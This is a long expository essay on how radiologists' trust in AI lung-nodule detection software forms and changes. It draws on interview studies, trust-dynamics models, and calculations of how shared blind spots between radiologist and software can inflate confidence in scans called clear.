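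These were brief written cases, without lawyers, expert witnesses or jury deliberation, so the percentages don't predict real verdicts. A radiologist who has heard of the results may still change her behaviour. Grayson Baird, a co-author, told Penn State, "If you disagree with AI and you're wrong, this will be used against you."

Patients' reactions are similarly one-sided. In *Patient Reactions to Artificial Intelligence–Clinician Discrepancies*, Madanay (2025) asked 1,606 US adults to imagine that they had had a lung screening scan. Some received a report from a radiologist alone, and others received one in which a radiologist and AI agreed. In the other two versions, the radiologist and AI disagreed. One reader measured the nodule at 7 mm and advised another scan in six months, while the other measured it at 9 mm and advised immediate further tests.

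When the radiologist advised less testing than the AI, participants' agreement with her averaged 4.01 on a six-point scale, compared with 4.55 to 4.63 in the other three versions. Only 47.9% chose to follow her advice, compared with 63% to 64.5% in the others. Participants also rated her lower as a provider. There were no such drops when the radiologist advised more testing than the AI.

The reaction depended partly on what people generally want from medicine. Those who want everything possible done were especially critical of the radiologist who advised less. Those who want only what is necessary objected to the radiologist who advised more, but they didn't agree significantly more with the one who advised less. The experiment concerned a disagreement about a nodule that both had found. Patients might react differently to a mark on a blood vessel that the radiologist dismissed, if the report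 mentioned it at all.

Jurors and patients both give the radiologist a reason to accept a doubtful mark, and her patients bear most of the burden. In the example, she dismissed three correct marks, so extra caution could help her report at most three more nodules. If that caution raised the share of false marks she accepts from 1% to 5%, she would report about 24 false nodules across the 240 scans instead of five.

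## How trust changes during the first year of use

A radiologist has an opinion of detection software before she first uses it. She may have used other AI tools, heard colleagues praise or mock this one, or noticed who made it. Her own experience then starts to replace these impressions. Within a few months she may be checking every mark the software makes, glancing at the marks before she signs the report, or no longer opening them.

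### What radiologists bring to a new tool

Chupetlovska, Georganta and colleagues (2026), in *From resistance to reliance*, interviewed 18 radiologists at hospitals in Amsterdam and Zurich about what makes them trust AI. All 18 had used AI before, and their tools included software for lung nodules. Eleven described their general attitude as positive and five as mixed. Much of the goodwill, though, was about what AI might do in the future. Radiologists with mixed attitudes tended to think that current tools were overhyped or too narrow.

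Before radiologists have used a tool themselves, they rely on other people's experience with it. Ten of the 18 interviewees said colleagues' opinions influenced their trust, especially good experiences reported by people they knew or respected. Sixteen cared which institution was behind the software and preferred universities, university hospitals and non-commercial research groups to private companies. Eleven wanted evidence such as large trials or peer-reviewed papers. Two said a good reputation might persuade them to try a tool, but adopting it would still depend on its accuracy.

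Nine of the 18 interviewed radiologists said they would like AI to do second reading. However, most of the group also wanted the output instantly or already on the screen while they read, and all 18 cared about saving time. These wishes are hard to satisfy together because second reading takes longer than reading unaided. Three would accept some delay if patients benefited, while two would reject even a very accurate program if it slowed them down significantly.

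Chupetlovska and colleagues counted who mentioned each theme, so a radiologist who never brought up her colleagues may still be influenced by them. The radiologists who took part were probably more interested in AI than those who declined. The team interviewed everyone only once, so the study can't show whether these attitudes change when a new program arrives.

### A year with new software in Brisbane

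Naicker, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing an Artificial Intelligence Decision Support System in Radiology*, followed a large public hospital in Brisbane as it introduced a commercial program that examined several organs on CT scans. Four radiologists had tried the program in 2021 and liked it. The researchers held 43 interviews with staff who worked on chest CT: 20 with registrars, who are radiologists in training, 16 with consultants and seven with radiographers, who take the scans. They held 16 in the year before the software arrived, nine during an eight-week rollout and 18 in the year afterwards.

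They then counted the barriers (anything that discouraged use of the software) and enablers (anything that encouraged it) in the transcripts. The last two rows of the table show the average number of each per interview.

| | Before | Rollout | Year after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews | 16 | 9 | 18 |
| Barriers | 56 | 55 | 82 |
| Technological barriers | 12 | 31 | 41 |
| Enablers | 18 | 14 | 33 |
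| Barriers per interview | 3.5 | 6.1 | 4.6 |
| Enablers per interview | 1.1 | 1.6 | 1.8 |

Barriers per interview peaked during the rollout and then fell by about a quarter, while enablers per interview rose at every stage. The final stage had the most barriers in total, but it also had twice as many interviews as the rollout. These figures are rough because a complaint about screen layout counts as much as a refusal to use the software.

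Before the software arrived, nearly half of the barriers staff identified were hospital matters such as training and planning. They were fairly open to the software itself, and one registrar thought it would be "almost negligent not to look at it". A consultant who had used other commercial tools was warier and predicted that "you could spend all day circling these things".

During the rollout, the software produced many extra images and tables and marked things that were not nodules. One registrar called this "a splatter approach". Another had to go back through the scan to check marks that turned out to be something else. Some staff did not know the software had gone live, and few used it much. By the end of the eight weeks, more than half of the barriers were technological, compared with about a fifth before.

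Over the following year, some of the radiologists settled on using the software as a final check. One consultant looked for nodules first and then compared the result with the software's. Another had usually written the report before opening the output, and seldom changed the report afterwards. A third found the software useful as a checklist for complicated scans with many findings. Two-thirds of the enablers reported at this stage were technological, and many came from people who used the software in these ways.

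Other radiologists stopped paying attention to the software. One consultant called its output clutter and usually ignored it, and another complained that it had circled faeces in the colon. A senior consultant compared it to "the registrar with clever ideas, but they're all wrong". Naicker and colleagues do not report how many radiologists were in each group.

Besides false marks, the consultant who ignored the output objected that reporting every little dot in the chest would take ten pages that nobody would read. Many of those dots may have been real nodules too small to matter, so a mark can be correct and still useless to the radiologist. A second reader is also of little use if its marks are not ready when the first reading ends. One consultant held back finished reports for a few hours in case the software's results came in later.

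Naicker and colleagues conclude that the early false marks and clutter damaged trust, and that the mistrust persisted even after the software's performance improved. The interviews support the first claim well, but the second is weaker because the paper also describes problems with accuracy, reliability and speed as unresolved in the final stage. The improvement was mainly in the software's connection to the hospital's other systems. The researchers did not measure the software's sensitivity or count its false marks, so a radiologist who still distrusted it after a year may have been right to do so.

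The study is also weak as a record of how individuals change. Only nine people gave interviews at more than one stage, and the researchers treated every interview as a separate case. Staff rotated through the department, so some of the difference between stages may reflect different people. Staffing improved and the backlog of scans eased over the same period, so everyone had less reason to want help. The program covered several organs, and an obviously wrong mark on the bowel could also lower a radiologist's opinion of its marks on the lung. The study was limited to one hospital.

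### Worries that faded and worries that grew in Glasgow

Steel, Duncan and colleagues (2026), in *Patient and staff acceptability of an artificial intelligence software*, interviewed 16 National Health Service staff in Glasgow, Scotland, before a program called qXR arrived, and 14 of them again at least five months after it went into use. Seven of the 14 were radiologists. The program moved chest X-rays with signs of lung cancer to the front of the queue. Radiologists saw its interpretation when they reported an X-ray, but it was not a second reader.

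Before the rollout, radiologists worried about the legal risk of disagreeing with the software. Some remained wary at first, but they soon became comfortable overriding it and came to believe that it would not make liability a bigger problem. The mock-juror experiments suggest that they may be underestimating the risk in court. Most staff also became less concerned about workflow and believed that patients with suspicious X-rays were getting CT scans sooner.

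Doubts about accuracy, however, grew. Most staff had expected too many false alarms, and the radiologists and radiographers had predicted that they would accept some. After several months of use, few found the number acceptable. Three of the seven radiologists had no confidence in the software's ability to detect signs of lung cancer, although they felt confident operating it. It seems hard to predict how annoying false alarms will be, so a radiologist's tolerance before the rollout is a poor guide to their tolerance afterwards.

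The radiologists who reported the most chest X-rays were often the least convinced by the software. Three who reported them regularly found that it slowed them down, and one estimated reporting 1,400 a week instead of 1,500. This radiologist had found several cancers that the software missed, and wanted to see two or three months in which it caught cancers that the radiologist had missed. That is a demanding test for software meant to sort a queue, and would be for a second reader too if the radiologist misses few nodules.

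Steel and colleagues knew of staff who refused to have anything to do with the software, but only one of those staff volunteered for an interview. The study therefore probably makes opinion across the department look more favourable than it was.

### A simple model of learned trust

Interviews show the direction in which trust moved but not how much each good or bad experience contributed. Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, offer a simple way to think about it. They treat trust as a running estimate between 0 and 1, based on a count of good experiences, G, and a count of bad ones, B:

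trust = G / (G + B)

In a simplified version, each useful output adds 1 to G and each useless output adds w to B, so if w is 2, a useless output counts twice as much as a useful one. In the full model, useful outputs also have an adjustable weight, and the formula gives the average of a beta distribution, a curve that shows how plausible each value between 0 and 1 is. The curve narrows as the radiologist sees more outputs, so each new output changes the estimate less than the one before.

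Suppose a radiologist starts with G at 7 and B at 3. Her trust is 0.70, as if she had already seen ten outputs and found seven of them useful. This starting point represents everything that shaped her trust before she used the AI, such as her colleagues' opinions and the maker's reputation. She then sees 20 outputs, 12 useful and eight useless.

With equal weights, her trust falls to (7 + 12) / (7 + 12 + 3 + 8) = 19/30, or 0.63.

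With failures counted double, it falls to (7 + 12) / (7 + 12 + 3 + 16) = 19/38, or 0.50.

If the software remains useful 60% of the time, the radiologist's initial trust gradually stops mattering. If she weighs successes and failures equally, her trust settles at 0.60. If she counts failures double, it settles at about 0.43, and more experience of the same kind will not raise it.

The radiologist's trust depends heavily on what she counts as an output. In the earlier example, the software made 40 false marks for every correct mark on a nodule she had missed. If she counted only new marks, her trust would sink towards 0.02. If she also credited the software for marking nodules she had already found, there would be 85 correct marks to 480 false ones, and her trust would settle at about 0.15. A radiologist who thinks well of such software must be counting differently. She may judge it scan by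 scan, or she may hardly count a false mark that takes two seconds to dismiss. Three of the radiologists interviewed by Chupetlovska and colleagues would accept some false alarms if they could check them quickly and the software caught things a human might miss. Two consultants in Brisbane could have seen the same marks and reached opposite opinions because they counted them differently.

Guo and Yang tested the full model on 39 people who monitored four simulated drones searching for threats. The participants rated their trust after each of 100 trials. Using a person's first ten ratings and one in every ten after that, the model predicted the remaining ratings with a typical error of 0.07, lower than that of two older models. For most people, failures affected trust more than successes did. The model did not suit people whose trust swung widely from trial to trial, or the four participants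 who reported very low trust almost throughout, whatever the drones did.

The model also assumes that the machine's reliability stays constant and that the user finds out at once whether it was right. A radiologist can often tell within seconds that the software has marked a blood vessel rather than a nodule, but she may never find out about a nodule that they both missed. The failures she knows about are therefore likely to include many harmless false marks and few of the misses that could hurt a patient.

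### Whether trust is easier to lose than to regain

Naicker and colleagues repeat the common claim that trust is far easier to lose than to regain. They take it from a 2023 review of AI in healthcare and did not test it in their own interviews.

Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021), in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, measured how much people's trust in automated recommendations rose and fell. They showed 75 people a series of pictures and then gave them 40 memory tests. In each test, the participant first picked which of two pictures had appeared before and then saw an automated recommendation, the same order as in second reading. The participant then made a final choice, learned whether it was correct and rated their trust in the recommendations from 0 to 100. Wrong recommendations lowered trust by 3.7 to 5.0 points on average, while correct ones raised it by 1.2 to 1.9. In comparisons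 where the participant's own answers were the same, a wrong recommendation changed trust about three times as much as a correct one.

The simple model produces a good part of the gap without any special sensitivity to failure, so the gap supports the claim less strongly than it appears to. For the radiologist who starts at 0.70 and gives every output equal weight, one useful output raises trust to 0.73, while one useless output lowers it to 0.64, a change more than twice as large. The drop is larger because, when her trust is high, she roughly expects a success and a failure surprises her. At a trust of 0.75, someone who weighs both equally would react exactly three times as strongly to a failure as to a success.

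Participants' final ratings suggest that they gave failures some extra weight. When the recommendations were right 70%, 80% and 90% of the time, final trust averaged 57, 74 and 82. Trust would eventually reach 70, 80 and 90 if participants weighted successes and failures equally, and about 54, 67 and 82 if they counted failures double. The observed ratings are closer to double weighting in two of the three groups. This comparison is only suggestive, because a trust rating of 74 need not mean the person thinks the machine is right 74% of the time. The participants were also young adults doing a memory task, with no patients involved.

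Yang and colleagues found that changes in trust also depended on the participant's own answers. A correct recommendation raised trust by 1.9 points when it led a participant to correct a wrong first answer, but by 1.2 when the participant had been right from the start. A wrong recommendation lowered trust by 5.0 points when it led a participant to abandon a correct answer, and by 3.7 when the participant kept that answer. For a second reader, this would mean that a mark on a missed nodule raises trust more than a mark on one already in the report, and that a false mark lowers trust less if the radiologist rejects it.

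Lost trust can recover within a single session. In an experiment described in *When Robots Say No* (2025), a robot did something that sharply lowered participants' trust. By the end, participants who had received an explanation from the robot had an average trust score of 7.89, nearly back to where they had started, while those who received no explanation averaged only 6.21. But a single session with a robot may not show how radiologists' trust changes over a year of reading scans.

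To regain trust in a system, people also have to notice that it has improved. Pareek, Velloso and Goncalves (2024) point out that people who cannot judge an AI's accuracy may not regain trust in it even after it improves. Radiologists would notice some improvements sooner than others. If an update halves the number of false marks, a radiologist who still looks at them will notice within days. If it raises sensitivity from 80% to 90%, she may need months to see any difference, because the extra nodules are few and she will have found most of them herself.

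A radiologist who has stopped looking at the output will notice neither. Suppose the eight useless outputs in the example come first. Her trust drops from 0.70 to 0.39 if successes and failures count equally, and to 0.27 if failures count double. If she keeps looking, the 12 useful outputs that follow raise it to 0.63 or 0.50, respectively. If she stops looking after the first eight, her trust stays low. This seems the most likely way for early mistrust to become permanent. It fits the accounts from Brisbane, where clinicians tended to bypass the software when it was slow or inaccurate, although nobody there recorded who opened the output or how often.

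### First impressions

In the model, the order of good and bad outputs affects how trust develops but not where it ends up, as long as the user keeps looking at the outputs. Experiments on first impressions suggest that people do not always behave this way.

Nourani, King and Ragan (2020), in *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust*, asked 116 people to review 40 photographs of insects and similar animals that a simulated AI had labelled. The AI got 19 right and 21 wrong. Depending on the condition, participants saw either all the correct labels first or all the wrong ones first. Some participants had studied entomology for at least a year, and others knew little or nothing about it. All of them rated their trust after every five photographs.

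The order made a large difference to the people who knew about insects. Those who saw the correct labels first started with high trust and lost some of it when the errors came. Those who saw the errors first had lower average trust than any other group, and their trust changed much less over the session, even though almost all the labels in the second half were correct. Novices trusted the AI about equally in both orders because they could not recognise its mistakes. Radiologists are more like the people who knew about insects, at least with false marks, since they can usually tell a vessel from a nodule. But no nodule program makes all its errors in a single run, so the effect should be weaker in a hospital.

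Other evidence is mixed on whether early errors reduce trust more than late ones. A project summary by Indiana University's *Reducing Polarization through Generative AI* reports that users lose more trust when an AI makes errors early in a session than late, even if it is accurate after the early errors. A student conference abstract published by the Berlin University Alliance (2025) reports the reverse, with higher trust after an early error than after a late one. How far participants followed the AI's advice did not differ between the two conditions, and the abstract's author suspected that many had not noticed the errors.

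In a short experiment, a late error may lower reported trust more than an early one because it is fresh when the researcher asks about trust. Over a year of use, the early period probably matters more, since that is when radiologists decide whether the program's marks are worth opening. If a department switches on a program before fixing obvious faults, or without introductory training, it risks some radiologists giving up on the program in the first weeks.

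### Learning where the software goes wrong

Radiologists who keep using the software can learn something more useful than how much to trust it overall. For *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Sriviboon and Jiamsanguanwong (2026) interviewed 11 radiologists in Thailand who had used chest X-ray software daily for four years, and ten AI experts, most of them at universities. The radiologists each read about 31 chest X-rays a day, or roughly 25,000 over the four years, assuming 200 working days a year.

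Several of the radiologists had settled into the same routine. They looked at the X-ray, formed a preliminary diagnosis, then opened the software's output and compared it with the X-ray. If the software flagged something they had not seen, they examined that spot again before deciding. They were using the software as a second reader, although the researchers had not selected them for working this way.

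With use, the radiologists learned which mistakes to expect. The software repeatedly flagged nipple shadows, heart monitor leads and parts of bones as abnormalities. The radiologists rechecked the kinds of finding it often got wrong and moved faster through those it handled well. But to one radiologist, a program that kept misreading the same obvious things felt unreliable, and he or she wanted a way to report the errors.

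The simple model can represent this kind of learning if the radiologist keeps a separate count for each kind of case. Suppose ten of the 20 outputs in the example are marks near the hilum, and three of those are useful. The other ten are elsewhere in the lung, and nine of those are useful. If she starts both counts at 7 and 3 and weighs everything equally, her trust ends at 0.50 near the hilum and 0.80 elsewhere. A single count would give 0.63, which is too high near the hilum and too low elsewhere. Separate counts bring her closer to calibrated reliance, but they take longer to build because each uses only part of her experience.

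Few departments offer ideal conditions for learning how the software behaves. In Brisbane, rotating staff used it intermittently, which gave them less chance to become familiar with it. A new version can also make different mistakes, leaving experienced users with outdated expectations.

Most interviewees in Thailand believed that doctors more often trust such software too little than too much. Sriviboon and Jiamsanguanwong illustrate this with a remark from an AI developer, but did not measure how often anyone wrongly accepted or rejected a finding. Some radiologists saw risks in both too much and too little trust. One thought that new graduates were more likely to accept the output without question. Another described doctors who accepted wrong results because they were afraid to disagree with them, and confident senior doctors who saw no need for the AI.

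Each radiologist recalled what they had learned in a single interview, and the radiologists had used different programs. The study required at least three years of experience with the software, which excluded anyone who had tried it and given up in the first year.

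## How agreement and occasional catches reassure the radiologist

Some of the radiologists in Brisbane settled on using the software as a final check and seldom changed their reports afterwards, but such a check can still be reassuring. A radiologist who has found no nodules can't be certain there are none, and she will probably feel better about signing the report if the software has found none either. Whether she should feel better depends on how often the software misses the same nodules she does, which is hard for her to find out.

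### Three departments in one hospital

*To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments* (2022) gives the fullest account of this reassurance. Starting in January 2019, Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina spent ten months at a teaching hospital in a large American city, and they call the hospital Urbanside. They watched radiologists work for more than 500 hours, took notes on over 1,000 diagnoses and conducted 33 interviews. The 40 radiologists they studied worked in chest, breast and children's imaging, and each department had its own AI tool. All three tools used neural networks and showed their results without explanation. In all three departments, radiologists formed their own opinion before looking at the tool's result.

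The chest radiologists read the thicker CT slices first and then the 1-mm ones. They often doubted what they had seen. One wondered aloud whether she was hallucinating a nodule behind two ribs, and another finished a search with "Hopefully I'm not missing anything." They then clicked an icon to see the software's marks.

The radiologists were relieved when they found no nodules and the software didn't either. "Any time that happens, it puts a big smile on my face," one said. Another felt very comfortable reporting that there were no nodules once the software had found none either. In these cases, the radiologists moved quickly to the final report.

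Most of the time, though, the radiologists and the software disagreed. The software regularly left out nodules that the radiologists had found, and even more often it marked spots they had not reported. The radiologists could not tell why it had marked one spot and not another that looked similar, so they went back to the scan. They zoomed in, scrolled through the neighbouring slices, changed the contrast and compared the spot with earlier scans. One radiologist examined three unexpected marks, added two of them to his findings as nodules and rejected the third. Another quickly rejected two marks because they were on normal bone protruding into view. According to Lebovitz and colleagues, these radiologists regularly changed their first opinion, and they were more confident in their final one even when they overruled the software.

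One radiologist always wanted to go back to the software because she knew that "every now and then it picks up something real." She explained that it sometimes found things she had looked at herself and ignored. When its results failed to load for a scan, she messaged the technician, phoned when no reply came, and started another case while she waited. After learning that the cause was a technical fault, she scrolled through the scan several more times and reluctantly wrote her report without the software.

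### Why the breast radiologists ignored a similar tool

The breast radiologists also read first and then clicked to see the marks, and they too disagreed with the software in most cases. But they usually glanced at its marks and dismissed them. If the software had not marked something that worried them, they ignored the missing mark too. One said that the tool wasn't helping anybody and was just another step. Some saw a use for it in very dense breast tissue, where tiny calcium deposits are hard to see, but even there it marked many deposits that didn't matter.

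Lebovitz and colleagues suggest three reasons why radiologists in one department examined the software's results while those in another did not. One is whether the tool reduces the uncertainty that troubles them most. Chest radiologists worried mainly about overlooking a nodule, and a mark helps with that. Breast radiologists also worried about overlooking things, but they worried more about whether an abnormality they had already found was cancer, and a mark on a scar or an old calcium deposit did not help them decide.

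Time may be another reason. Each breast radiologist typically assessed over 100 patients a day and spent less than three minutes on each. Chest radiologists were also under pressure but told the researchers the extra minutes were worth it.

The researchers also point to how much a radiologist can check in the images. A chest CT lets her follow a suspicious dot through many thin slices and see whether it is part of a vessel. The pediatric radiologists had much less to work with, because they estimated the maturity of a child's skeleton from one X-ray of the hand, using a textbook with a picture for each year of age. Their software gave answers such as 11 years and 8 months, more precise than their own method allowed. When they disagreed with it, they could only look at the same X-ray and textbook again, and they rarely changed their minds.

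Three departments are too few to separate these plausible explanations, because the departments differed in task, images and workload. General attitudes to AI probably don't explain the difference, since radiologists in all three welcomed new technology, and senior and junior radiologists used the tools in similar ways. Lebovitz and colleagues did not measure how often each tool's marks were correct. If the breast tool made many more useless marks for each useful one, the breast radiologists may simply have learned that from experience.

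### Agreement and memory

The chest radiologists were reassured by agreement with the software when neither had found a nodule on the current scan, and by the memory of nodules the software had caught in the past. These two kinds of reassurance feel similar but justify different conclusions.

A catch is strong evidence because the radiologist can check it. The software marks a spot, and she looks again and sees a nodule she had missed. She now knows that the software can find some nodules she misses, which is a good reason to keep checking its output. The radiologist who delayed her report was sensible in this respect. She could not know which scan would produce the next catch, so skipping the software on any scan carried some risk.

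But she can't tell from the software's catches how many nodules they both missed. If she remembers it catching 12 nodules that she had missed, she may have missed 13 in total on those scans, or 50. If the software flags nothing on the next scan, that would be much stronger evidence that she missed nothing if the total were 13 than if it were 50.

Agreement seems to raise confidence even when the software is far from perfect. In Ewals and colleagues' simulated reading room, radiologists did not change their nodule count in 113 of 140 assessments after seeing the AI's output. Their confidence in their cancer prediction changed more often in these assessments than in those where they revised the count, and it mostly rose. *Assistive AI in Lung Cancer Screening* reports that readers in the United States and Japan were also more confident with AI, even though they said it had marked the most concerning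 nodule in only 89% of the American cancer cases and 75% of the Japanese ones.

Some of the relief at Urbanside may have come from being able to finish the report, since the radiologist has nothing more to check when the software makes no marks. We can't tell from the fieldwork whether a radiologist who smiled at a scan with no marks was relieved for the patient or glad to move on.

### What the software's silence is worth

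The value of agreement can be calculated. Suppose that 15% of scans contain one nodule worth reporting, and that the radiologist misses 20% of these nodules and raises no false alarms. Out of 1,000 scans, 150 contain a nodule. She finds 120 and misses 30. She therefore calls 880 scans clear, 850 correctly and 30 wrongly. The risk that a scan she calls clear contains a nodule is 30/880, or 3.4%.

She now opens the software's output. Suppose the software marks nothing on half of the clear scans, or 425, and makes at least one false mark on each of the others. On each of the 30 scans with a nodule she missed, assume it either marks the nodule or marks nothing. The table compares software that misses 10% of those nodules with software that misses 50%.

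| Per 1,000 scans | Misses 10% of her missed nodules | Misses 50% of her missed nodules |
|---|---|---|
| Nodules the radiologist missed | 30 | 30 |
| Of these, marked by the software | 27 | 15 |
| Of these, missed by both | 3 | 15 |
| Clear scans with no marks | 425 | 425 |
| All scans on which both find nothing | 428 | 440 |
| Risk of a nodule on such a scan | 0.7% | 3.4% |

If the first program marks nothing on a scan, the risk that she missed a nodule there falls to about a fifth of what it was. The second program marks nothing on half of the scans with a missed nodule and also on half of the clear scans, so the absence of marks leaves the risk unchanged and gives her no more reason to feel safe. The program is still useful, because its marks lead her to 15 of the nodules she missed.

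The assumption that the software makes no marks when it misses a nodule is pessimistic, because it may still put a false mark on a vessel elsewhere. If it does this as often as it makes false marks on clear scans, half of the shared misses will be on scans with a mark. The risk when the software makes no marks then falls to 0.4% with the first program and 1.7% with the second. So even with the weaker program, an absence of marks would halve the risk, though it would not nearly eliminate it.

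On either assumption, the important figure is the share of the nodules she misses that the software also misses. Because the software tends to do worse on those nodules, a program advertised as 90% sensitive may miss far more than 10% of them.

### Shared blind spots

*Deep learning for the detection of benign and malignant pulmonary nodules* shows how large the difference can be on CT. In this 2023 test, Hendrix, Hendrix and colleagues had five chest radiologists independently mark nodules on 200 routine scans from two Dutch hospitals. Two more radiologists used the national cancer registry to find cancers the five had missed. The researchers then ran their own software at a setting that averaged one false mark per scan.

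The scans contained 278 metastases, which are tumours that have spread to the lung from elsewhere. The software missed 25 of them (9%). It missed 20 of the 82 that most of the radiologists had also missed (24%), but only five of the 196 that most of them had found (less than 3%). It was therefore nearly ten times as likely to miss a metastasis that most of the radiologists had missed as one that most had found. In the calculation above, raising the shared miss rate from 10% to 24% would raise the risk under the pessimistic assumption from 0.7% to about 1.7%.

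Some of the results from Hendrix and colleagues are more reassuring. Many of the patients had several metastases, and the software found at least one overlooked metastasis in 24 of the 26 patients in whom most radiologists had missed any. A single mark is enough to send a radiologist back to the scan, so patients for whom the software gave no such prompt were rarer than a count of individual nodules would suggest. If a patient has only one nodule, however, the software has only one chance to prompt a second look. Most of the radiologists also found all 59 of the cancers that had started in the lung, while the software missed three. These cancers were much larger than the metastases, and the radiologists knew they were looking for nodules, so radiologists and the software may miss more of the same nodules in everyday reading.

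The radiologists and the software shared some weaknesses. Of the software's 52 misses of all kinds, 28 were solid nodules on or near the lining of the lung, where the radiologists also often missed them. Both had trouble with nodules next to blood vessels. But the software could often help with nodules at the base of the lungs and in a pocket beside the oesophagus, which radiologists also tended to overlook.

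Evidence from chest X-rays is mixed. *A Systematic Review* (2025) reports that AI found 69 of 131 nodules that radiologists had missed in routine practice, and eight of 15 cases that every radiologist had missed. In both comparisons, the AI missed 47%, close to the 50% in the calculation. In *Validation of a Deep Learning Algorithm* (2020), software did much better, finding seven of eight nodules that radiologists in the NLST had missed. Eight nodules are too few to show that this program rarely misses the same nodules as radiologists in general.

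The software and the radiologist can miss the same nodules partly because they look at the same image. If the patient breathed during the scan, it is blurred for both. *Deep Learning-based Artificial Intelligence Improves Accuracy of Error-prone Lung Nodules* links missed cancers on CT to small size, a hazy appearance and a central position. These features were also typical of the nodules that software missed in *Performance of artificial intelligence-based software for the automatic detection of lung lesions*, although that test used X-rays. Software also learns from nodules that people have marked, so if those people overlook a certain kind of nodule, it may learn to treat that kind as normal tissue.

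Radiologists don't seem to allow for this overlap. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) found that professional radiologists treated the AI's predictions as statistically independent of their own information, as if the two rested on separate evidence.

In *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026) model the effect of this mistake. They divide the evidence into cues and define overlap as the share of the AI's cues that the person already has. Suppose the radiologist and the software are equally capable and, starting from even odds, each one's evidence alone would give 9 to 1 odds that the scan is clear. If their evidence is independent, the combined odds are 81 to 1, and the risk of a nodule is 1.2%. If half of the cues overlap, the correct odds are only about 19 to 1, and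 the risk is 5%. If all of them overlap, the odds stay at 9 to 1 and the risk at 10%, because the software adds no new evidence.

In this example, the radiologist calls the scan clear however much the software's blind spots overlap with hers. Counting the shared evidence twice doesn't change her decision, but it makes her more confident than she should be. Her report may be the same as it would have been without the software, yet she feels much safer about it.

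Better software won't necessarily reduce the overlap between what the AI and the radiologist find. In the model, if a more capable AI picks up more cues at random from the same pool, the share of its cues that the person already has stays the same on average. Reducing the overlap requires software that is good at finding what radiologists miss, which is a different goal from finding more nodules overall.

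However, Agarwal's radiologists also gave the AI's predictions too little weight, which can partly offset the error of ignoring the overlap. Kong and colleagues show that some distrust can protect a person who makes that error. A sceptical radiologist may therefore end up with about the right level of confidence without having thought about shared blind spots.

### Why experience may not correct the feeling

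A radiologist who finds something suspicious usually learns more about it. In *Social networks and expertise development for Australian breast radiologists*, radiologists who read mammograms said they got feedback when they sent a patient for more imaging or a biopsy, with the final answer coming from the pathologist. A patient with a clear scan has no biopsy, so the radiologist doesn't get that answer.

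If a cancer appears later, the radiologist who read the earlier scan may not find out. Experts on diagnostic error interviewed for *Understanding the roles of three academic communities* said this information is hard to collect when another clinician makes the correct diagnosis, and harder when that happens in another health system. One said that a doctor who never hears about a wrong diagnosis will never improve.

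Screening programmes give radiologists more chance of feedback because people come back for another scan. In an early programme described in *Results of three-year mass screening programme for lung cancer* (2001), 16 of the 25 cancers found in 1997 were visible on the scans from 1996. But that feedback came a year late, and only because somebody reviewed the earlier scans. Other cancers are diagnosed before the next scan is due. *Incidence Lung Cancer after a Negative CT Screening* cites a study of 44 such cases in the NLST, in which 32 of the cancers were at an advanced stage and 37 of the patients died of the disease.

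Even with perfect follow-up, an individual radiologist would learn slowly. Over 10,000 scans, the better program in the table would miss 30 of the nodules that she also missed, and the worse one would miss 150. If one in 20 of those nodules is cancer, that means one or two missed cancers with the better program and seven or eight with the worse one, spread over years of work. To learn from them, she would have to hear about each cancer, find the old scan and check whether the software had missed it too.

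The agreement she sees every day makes the worse program look slightly better. Over the same 10,000 scans, she would agree with the better program that 4,280 were clear, and with the worse program that 4,400 were. The worse program agrees with her more often because it shares more of her blind spots. It also makes fewer catches, 150 instead of 270, but she has no way of knowing how many to expect.

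Experiments suggest that people judge an adviser by agreement when they have no better evidence. In one experiment for *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, Pescetelli and Yeung (2018) asked 46 people to decide which of two boxes contained more dots. Participants answered, heard the opinion of one of four virtual advisers, and then gave a final answer. Each adviser was right about 80% or 60% of the time and agreed with the participant about 80% or 60% of the time, with one adviser for each combination. Half of the participants heard a tone whenever their final answer was wrong, and the others never learned whether they were right.

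Participants who got feedback trusted the accurate advisers more, although agreement still had some influence. Among those without feedback, agreement affected trust but accuracy made no detectable difference.

Two of the advisers show why this is a problem. Participants got about seven of every ten decisions right. Both advisers agreed with 5.5 of the seven correct answers on average, but the accurate one agreed with only 0.5 of the three wrong answers, while the inaccurate one agreed with 2.5. A participant's chance of being right therefore rose from 70% to 92% when the accurate adviser agreed, but fell slightly, to 69%, when the inaccurate one did. Participants should have been a little less confident when the inaccurate adviser agreed with them, but without feedback they had no direct way to discover this.

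Lu and Yin (2021), in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, found a similar pattern with software. People predicted whether speed daters would want to see their dates again, with help from a model. The model matched most people's answers on 40%, 70% or 100% of the first 20 cases, all of which were cases people tended to be confident about. When people had no information about the model's accuracy, they relied on it more if it had agreed with them more often. Lu and Yin warn that people may therefore rely too much on models that share their biases and too little on models that could make up for those biases.

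Neither experiment involved radiologists, who can at least check the software's marks for themselves. But when a radiologist and the software both find nothing, she has no mark to check and learns mainly that the software agrees with her.

### The case for checking every disagreement

The chest radiologists at Urbanside may still have relied on their software soundly. They read the scan first, and they neither accepted nor dismissed the software's marks automatically. They also didn't need to know how the software worked to judge a mark, because the evidence was on the scan. A radiologist who scrolls through a marked spot and sees a nodule has a good reason to report it, even if the software's basis for marking it was poor.

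*Critical Engagement* (2025), a philosophy paper, supports this view. It argues that doctors can improve their practice by engaging critically with an AI's recommendation and then deciding whether to keep or change their own judgment. It also concludes that doctors should be able to understand how AI models reach their recommendations. Urbanside's software did not allow this, but the chest radiologists partly made up for it by examining the image themselves.

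There is also a case for their relief. Independent agreement is evidence, and the Dutch test suggests that good software finds about three-quarters of the small metastases that most radiologists miss. A radiologist is right to feel somewhat safer when such software flags nothing. She would be wrong only if she felt as safe as its overall sensitivity seems to justify, or if she searched less carefully because she expected its help.

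But the careful checking that Lebovitz and colleagues admired happened only when the radiologist and the software disagreed. When neither had found anything on a scan, the chest radiologists moved on quickly, which is understandable because re-reading every such scan would take a great deal of time. Their checking therefore protected patients from false marks and from nodules that only one of the two had missed, but a nodule that both had missed received no extra attention.

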